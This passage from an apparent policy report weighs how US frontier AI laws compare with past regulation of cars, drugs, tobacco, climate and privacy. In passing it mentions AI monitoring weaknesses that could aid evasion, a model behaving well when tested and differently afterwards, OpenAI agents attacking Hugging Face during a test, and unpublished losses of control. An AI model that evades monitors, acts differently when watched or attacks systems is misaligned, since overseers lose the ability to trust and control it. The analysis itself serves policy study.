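METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. They made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version could have been too confident in the monitoring. SB 53 similarly lets developers remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help someone evade it, but then somebody outside the company has to see the full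 version.

The federal government could do this through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI evaluates models by agreement with their developers and helps write voluntary standards. It has no legal power to demand a model, fine a company or stop a release. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used export law instead.

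CAISI's voluntary role makes companies more willing to cooperate and spares them the delays of a licensing system, but it also lets a developer refuse access to the model that most needs testing.

### Why drug approval is hard to copy

Some legislators want a regulator that can keep a model off the market, as the FDA can with a new drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes the FDA's system work. A company must test its drug, and the FDA uses the results to decide whether the company may move to the next stage or sell it. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want to keep the FDA's trust for future applications.

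Carpenter and Ezell identified six conditions that make approval practical for medicines. AI meets some of them only in part:

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A specific molecule | Others can change a model through further training or new tools |
| Known companies | A sponsor files each application | The main developers are known, but many other companies adapt their models |
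| Ways to measure risk | Trials look for familiar harms, such as liver damage | Some possible harms have never happened, so nobody can estimate their odds |
| Testing that others can see | Hospitals and outside scientists take part in trials | Developers do much of their testing in private |
| Development that others can see | Doctors and insurers would notice an unapproved drug | Large training runs need data centres, but small projects are easier to hide |
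| Supporting institutions | Established professions and a manageable number of companies | Professional standards are still forming |

Measuring risk may be the hardest problem to solve, because testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do this, and regulators missed it for years until university researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

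AI models can also cause harm before their release. A failed medicine usually stays in the laboratory, but someone could steal an unreleased model, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A regulator that waited until just before release to check a model would be too late to prevent these harms.

Drug regulation also has gaps after approval. Five years after companies won approval for new drugs in 2008, they had completed only 31 percent of the follow-up studies they had promised. Bank supervision takes far more people than AI regulators have. American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

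Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval regulation for AI. They thought better tests could help, and that regulators might detect unreported projects through their use of computing power. Regulators of frontier AI also have an advantage over those in many other industries, because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. Audits and incident reports could help officials learn what to test before a legislature gives them the power to refuse approval.

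### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Legislators must also decide which company a safety rule should bind. A hospital might buy software from a specialist company that has adapted a large developer's general model. Regulating only the specialist seems sensible because it knows how the hospital will use the product.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how safety regulation can go wrong. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The developer then chooses how much to spend on safety and performance, and the specialist decides how much to add to each. The two share the revenue from the final product, and that revenue depends on the product's safety and performance.

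Suppose, using invented scores, that without regulation the developer raises a product's safety to 4 out of 10 and the specialist then raises it to 6. The developer could save money by stopping at 2, but the specialist would then stop at 4 and the product would earn less. If a law requires specialists to reach at least 5, the developer can stop at 2 and leave the rest to the specialist, so the product ends up at 5 instead of 6.

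In Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule backfires only when the minimum safety level it sets is no higher than the companies would have reached without it, and never when it binds the developer alone. Suitable minimums for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, because neither can rely on the other to do the safety work.

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois should not backfire in this way, because they regulate developers. But they set no minimum level of safety, so the model is of little use for predicting how well they will work. It applies better to rules on particular uses of AI, such as Colorado's first AI Act and the EU's high-risk rules. Those rules put duties on developers as well as on the businesses that use their systems, which reduces the risk of backfiring if the developers' duties are strong enough.

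The model also assumes that strict penalties make companies comply, which is doubtful for a new law with few inspectors. It treats safety as a single number that specialists can only add to, although further training can remove an AI model's safeguards. No one has measured the effect in real companies. The result is a good reason against regulating only the last company in the chain, but it is not evidence that existing AI laws have made products less safe.

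### What helps a law last

A law is harder to abandon if outsiders can force officials to apply it. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national air-quality limits every five years, and people can sue if the agency misses the deadline. Carlson and Burtraw consider this one of the act's most powerful features, because an agency with complete discretion may do nothing. They also credit California, which has often shown that stricter car standards are practical before the federal government adopts them.

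They expected these arrangements to protect the act from the first Trump administration, but the arrangements have been less secure during the second. In June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions revoking California's permission to enforce several of its newest vehicle standards, and the state sued.

Outsiders have little power to enforce SB 53, although covered employees can sue over retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who counts as a protected whistleblower. Narayan (2026) proposed in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share confidential safety reports through an existing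 platform for financial regulators.

Insurers could also do some of the enforcement. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect a developer's precautions and charge careless companies more. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this could work for catastrophic AI risks if the law required developers to buy cover, preferably from a specialised insurer they jointly owned. Without such a requirement, insurers may compete by underpricing the risk or accept paperwork as proof of safety. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a stake in the idea.

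Dedicated funding helps protect an enforcer from legislators who would rather cut its budget than repeal its law. KPMG's comparison of the three states' frontier laws lists a fee that charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. However, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dedicated funding from the Federal Reserve, and hostile officials still halted its work in 2025. Congress nearly halved the bureau's maximum funding a few months later.

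Money is also of little use without staff who understand the industry and are willing to confront it. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranked federal agencies on several measures, including the share of staff with doctorates and the fines imposed on large companies. The EPA was in the top 5 percent on both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranked in the 88th percentile for expertise but the 48th for fines. A low ranking for fines does not prove weak enforcement, since companies that comply are not fined.

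Companies that have already paid to comply may defend a law, or at least stop fighting it. In 2019, when the Trump administration was weakening federal car standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter ones. They had planned for cleaner cars and wanted predictable rules. General Motors and Toyota sided with the administration, so past investment did not secure the whole industry's support.

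AI developers have invested in compliance too. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so a company could reuse much of its work across states. But a developer can stop publishing a safety framework more easily than a carmaker can redesign an engine. Yearly audits would give companies more staff and procedures to protect, but Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028.

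## Failed campaigns and where comparisons with AI break down

The Clean Air Act, the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, and the tobacco settlement all imposed binding rules on companies. Studying only successes like these is a form of selection bias, because it can show what successful campaigns had in common but not whether failed campaigns had it too.

Looking only at successful campaigns can exaggerate how much disasters help pass safety laws. Suppose 50 campaigns try to pass a safety law and ten succeed, eight of them after a disaster. If 32 of the 40 failed campaigns also followed a disaster, then disasters made no difference, because 20 percent of campaigns succeeded both after a disaster (eight of 40) and without one (two of ten).

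Research on AI regulation is open to this error. Anderson-Samways and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had mostly picked their case studies for advanced AI by intuition. They ranked federal agencies more systematically, but looked for high scores among agencies that Congress had already created. That suited their purpose of finding precedents for a future AI regulator, but it cannot explain why Congress creates some regulators and not others.

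Congress failed to limit greenhouse gases in 2010 and to pass a general privacy law in 2022 and 2024. In both cases supporters had several of the advantages that had helped earlier campaigns.

### How the climate bill failed in the Senate

Supporters of climate legislation started 2009 in a strong position. Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. The Supreme Court had ruled two years earlier that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the EPA might regulate them if Congress did nothing. California had passed its own climate law in 2006, and ten north-eastern states had begun to limit emissions from power plants. Even John McCain, the 2008 Republican presidential nominee, had sponsored climate bills.

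Industry was divided. In 2007 a group of large companies and environmental organisations had formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), whose members included General Electric and the coal-burning utility Duke Energy. USCAP campaigned for cap and trade, a system in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) describes how its members negotiated a detailed blueprint that would reduce the cost for important industries.

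The House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June 2009, according to Roll Call's *House Narrowly Passes Landmark Climate Bill* (2009). ProPublica's *House Vote 477* shows that eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. If those eight had voted no, the bill would have lost by 211 to 220.

The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Majority Leader Harry Reid gave up on it in July 2010, when no version had close to 60 votes and no Republican would support one.

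The split in industry helped supporters less than they had hoped. Companies that expected to gain from the House bill spent more on lobbying than companies that expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying worked better. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, estimates that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 percent to 42 percent. The researchers combined lobbying records with forecasts of how the bill would change the value of listed companies, then interpreted the results with a game-theoretic model, so the exact percentages depend on that model. The finding is a reason for caution about Callander's proposal to keep an industry divided, because the companies that a rule would hurt may lobby more effectively than the ones it would help.

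Environmentalists in Washington usually blamed the climate bill's failure on the recession or on President Obama, who they thought had put health reform first. Skocpol rejects both explanations because health reform became law in March 2010, in the same recession and under the same president. Obama had also helped round up House votes for the climate bill months before he did so for health reform.

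The comparison between the health and climate bills is useful but imperfect. In the Senate, 58 Democrats and two allied independents passed the health bill without any Republican votes. A climate bill could not pass that way because Democrats from coal and oil states would have opposed it. A recession may also do more damage to a bill that raises energy prices than to one that subsidises insurance.

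Johnston emphasises that regional problem. In 2002 coal produced more than half of the electricity in twenty states, which had 40 senators, one fewer than the 41 needed to block a bill. A limit on carbon would have raised costs for those states' industries long before it benefited the climate. The only early environmental benefit would have been an indirect fall in ordinary air pollutants such as fine particles, whereas the 1970 law promised visible results in most industrial cities.

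But the states' power plants do not explain why Republicans who had supported climate bills stopped doing so. Skocpol attributes this to pressure inside their party. Republican voters became much more sceptical of climate science from 2007, when Fox News began regularly presenting it as a hoax. Then the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in February 2009, helped challengers defeat moderate Republicans in primaries. Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight who had voted for the House bill, lost his party's Senate nomination in 2010. McCain also faced a primary challenger that year and abandoned the issue.

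Skocpol also faults USCAP for bargaining with insiders while health reformers built a coalition that reached into the states. Climate Central reported that Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, a leading member of USCAP, accused her of hindsight bias and said nobody had foreseen the Tea Party. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) agreed that few political analysts had foreseen it. Skocpol answers that environmental groups' own scorecards of congressional votes already showed how few moderate Republicans were left.

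An alarming event did not save the Senate climate bill. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, while senators were still negotiating. They had offered more offshore drilling to attract Republican votes, and the spill made that offer hard to defend. Environmental groups disagreed about whether the bill was still worth supporting.

The 2010 climate campaign lacked the competition between the parties that had helped drive regulation in 1970, when Nixon and Muskie each risked losing votes by promising too little. A Republican senator in 2010 had more to fear from promising anything at all. Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022 through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. It relied mainly on subsidies for clean energy instead of limits on emissions, and Republicans repealed much of it three years later.

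### Why privacy bills fail although industry wants one

Hills's theory that state laws push companies to ask Congress for a federal rule seemed to fit privacy well. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and four other states had followed by mid-2022. Technology companies complained about the "patchwork" of state laws (Butler 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*), and preemption became a central subject of the federal debate.

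The 2022 compromise bill would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed for a product or for certain permitted purposes, and given people a limited right to sue. In return, it would have overridden most state privacy laws. It cleared the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July, and 48 advocacy groups asked Speaker Nancy Pelosi to hold a floor vote. According to *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (Kerry, 2026), she declined because leaders in California, her own state, objected to losing part of their law. The bill would also have faced trouble in the Senate, because Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible committee, had not endorsed it.

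Cantwell and the House committee's new Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, tried again in 2024. Some Republicans objected to a section against discrimination in the use of personal data, so McMorris Rodgers removed it. Democrats and civil-society groups then withdrew their support. The committee cancelled its vote on 27 June, after word spread that Republican leaders would not bring the bill to the floor.

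Critics wanted opposite changes to the 2024 privacy bill. Majority Leader Steve Scalise objected to letting consumers sue, The Hill reported. An industry lobbyist said Republican leaders also thought the bill left too much state law in place, while attorneys general led by California's Rob Bonta wanted states free to go further, according to Roll Call's *Privacy bill markup canceled amid multi-front opposition* (2024). In 2019, Kerry had called preemption of state law and private lawsuits "endgame issues", meaning that plenty of workable texts exist but only a political choice can settle them.

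Nobody had to make that choice, because voters did not punish politicians for letting the bills die. This lack of voter pressure was the main missing driver. The best-known privacy scandal, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of data from millions of Facebook accounts, had broken in 2018. Privacy lawyer David Saunders said members of Congress give higher priority to the economy, immigration and national security (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*).

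State pressure was also weaker than it looked. By 2026 nineteen states had based their privacy laws on the same template, and most of those laws let companies decide what to collect as long as they disclosed it. When the 2024 vote was canceled, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *APRA markup cancelation is an opportunity to get privacy right*, asked Congress to copy the laws of Texas and Virginia. A business that can tolerate most state laws has little reason to accept private lawsuits in exchange for a federal law.

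Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress is most likely to override state laws after they start to conflict but before they become entrenched. For privacy, that moment may have passed. Supporters of a federal bill said at a June 2026 hearing that 22 states had privacy laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). More members of Congress therefore have a state law to defend, including Republicans, as CyberScoop's *House Republicans release national privacy legislation* pointed out. The latest Republican bill would override state laws broadly and give consumers no right to sue, so it offers Democrats less than either earlier bill did.

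The FRONTIER Act could fail in the same way. Lau and colleagues expect Hakeem Jeffries to become speaker in January 2027, and his home state of New York has a frontier law that a federal ceiling would weaken. The bill's new floor preemption avoids that conflict but gives companies less reason to want the bill. However, voter pressure is stronger for AI than it was for privacy. Quinlan quotes a privacy expert who listed catastrophic AI risk among the issues crowding privacy off Congress's agenda.

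### Seven differences that change the comparison

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so supporters of frontier laws have to argue from forecasts and near misses, as climate campaigners did. In 1937, by contrast, investigators could trace deaths to one company's elixir, and in 1970 people in Los Angeles could see the smog. The lack of a catastrophe makes regulation harder and weakens the comparisons with air pollution and with tobacco, where states could sue over money they had already spent. Smaller AI incidents can be easier to trace than lung cancer, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can record what the model did. California's complaint attributed the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents within four months. Tracing is much harder when someone has downloaded a model and runs it privately.

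A rule is easier to defend if companies know how to comply. Carmakers could not meet the Clean Air Act's limits at first, but everyone could agree to measure grams of pollutant per mile. There is no accepted unit for the risk that an AI model will help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. This makes a required level of safety much harder to legislate, and it weakens the comparison with car standards and with drug approval, which depends on clinical trials that regulators trust. The lack of a measure matters little for disclosure, and companies do know how to protect model weights, restrict what a model can reach during a test, and report incidents.

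AI also changes much faster than cars or medicines. METR estimated in November 2026, using mostly software tasks, that the time horizon of leading models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The SAFE AI Act draft would give companies 18 months before most of its duties started. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow 32-fold in those 18 months, for example from eight hours to 256 hours, which is more than six weeks of full-time work. Over a two-year Congress they would grow about 100-fold.

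The trend may not continue, and a model that works 32 times longer is not necessarily 32 times more dangerous. But a law that names particular tests could be obsolete before it takes effect. This weakens the comparison with medicines most, because a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. Speed might also help supporters of regulation, since new models keep causing alarm. Major alarms occurred in April, July and September 2026, whereas the first two steamboat laws were fourteen years apart.

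Foreign rivalry makes AI rules harder to pass. The Clean Air Act applied to every new car sold in the United States, including imports, so foreign carmakers gained no advantage in the American market. The same was true of medicines and cigarettes, so all three are poor guides to this part of the AI debate. Climate policy is a better guide. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty that exempted developing countries. The argument about foreign competition is also used outside AI. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has used it against strict privacy rules: "We're competing with China to innovate." The argument is stronger for AI because governments also want the technology for their armed forces.

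But rivalry can create support for some rules. In November 2026 the House leaders of both parties backed adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. A requirement to protect models from theft could appeal to the same members.

Governments buy and promote AI, which tends to make them reluctant to regulate it. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that Congress once told the Atomic Energy Commission to both promote and regulate nuclear power. After serious reactor accidents in 1961 and 1966, Congress created a separate regulator. The Commerce Department now has a similar conflict. It houses CAISI, which tests frontier models, and by May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers. In November, Trump and Vance personally pressed the board of Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, to reinstate its chief executive.

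The comparison with air pollution is weaker because the EPA had no duty to promote cars. Tobacco is evidence that government promotion need not protect an industry forever, because the federal government was still supporting tobacco prices when the states won their settlement. A government that buys AI can also write safety terms into its contracts without passing a law.

The small number of frontier developers makes regulation easier in most respects, although Olson's reasoning implies that a few large companies will organise well. A regulator can inspect five companies far more thoroughly than five thousand. The costs also fall in fewer places, and few members of Congress represent a frontier developer's headquarters. By contrast, a carbon limit raises costs wherever people burn coal, and a privacy law affects nearly every business with customer records, which is why the head of Kentucky's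 Chamber of Commerce testified at the June 2026 privacy hearing. The climate and privacy failures are therefore weaker warnings for AI than they appear, unless opponents persuade ordinary businesses that frontier rules will reach them.

Several developers say publicly that their own technology could be extremely dangerous. Legislators therefore do not have to overcome the kind of denial that cigarette companies kept up for decades, which makes regulation easier and weakens the comparison with tobacco. But a developer can give general warnings and still withhold specific incidents, as OpenAI did when it did not publish its losses of control.

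The U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) is the nearest precedent for companies asking for limits on themselves, and the bill it backed still failed. Companies' warnings can also make politicians suspect them of trying to shut out competitors. According to Mondaq's *Midterms & Tech Policy*, some technology executives favour slower development, while members of the Trump administration and congressional Republicans argue against limits.

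| | Air pollution | Medicines | Tobacco | Climate | Privacy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm visible and traceable? | Visible, with many sources | Often traceable to one product | Traceable through statistics | Hard to see or trace | Rarely noticed | Incidents often traceable; no catastrophe yet |
| Can companies comply? | Yes, after a few years | Yes, through trials | No safe cigarette, but they can limit marketing | Only at high cost in 2009 | Yes | Yes for reporting and security; no agreed proof of safety |
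| How fast does the product change? | Slowly | Hardly at all after approval | Slowly | Slowly | Quickly | Very quickly |
| How strong is foreign rivalry? | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| What else does government do? | Builds roads | Funds research and buys drugs | Supported farmers' prices | Leases land for drilling and mining | Buys data | Buys and promotes AI |
| How many companies? | A few carmakers, many factories | Many | A few | Thousands | Nearly every business | A few developers |
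| What do companies say about the danger? | Mostly dispute the cost of rules | Usually defend their products | Denied it for decades | Divided | Usually play it down | Several warn of catastrophe |
| Main federal limits | 1970 | 1938 and 1962 | 2009 | No economy-wide cap | No general law | No frontier law |

No older industry had the same mix of features as AI. AI resembles tobacco in having few companies, and climate change in involving distant harm and foreign rivalry. No earlier case is similar enough to use for predicting what will happen to a frontier AI bill.

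### Whether so few cases can show anything

A sceptic could conclude that these cases should not be used to find conditions. The table covers only six industries, but the seven differences would allow 128 combinations even if each had only two possible values. The entries are also matters of judgement. Someone who wanted to show that voter pressure decides everything could describe climate as an issue few voters cared about, while a supporter of another theory could point to the thousands who protested at town halls.

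Luck makes the problem worse. As Pooley told Climate Central, "Just because you lose a game doesn't mean the game plan was wrong." Suppose one analyst thinks USCAP's strategy gave the climate bill a 42 percent chance of passing and another thinks it gave only 10 percent. The first expected failure with probability 0.58 and the second with probability 0.90. An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the second a probability of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.58), or about 61 percent. That is a small change from 50 percent, even though the bill's defeat is the most closely studied failure in recent American environmental politics.

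This objection defeats any claim that a certain set of conditions gives a bill, say, a 70 percent chance of passing. It is less serious for claims about how a particular campaign failed, because a single campaign contains many observations. In 2024 advocacy groups withdrew their support from the privacy bill after McMorris Rodgers removed the section on discrimination. The order of events and the groups' own reasons support the view that this concession lost more votes than it gained. Data from more countries or decades would not make that evidence much stronger.

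Comparing closely matched campaigns also helps rule out explanations for failure. The climate and health bills went through the same Congress, so neither the recession nor the president can fully explain why one of them failed. Privacy and frontier AI bills are a similar pair. In 2026 both went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, both divided members over preemption, and Obernolte worked on both. If the new Congress passes a frontier law and again fails to pass a privacy law, a dispute over preemption alone cannot be enough to stop a technology bill. That test would be more convincing if researchers recorded which conditions they think each bill meets before they know the result.
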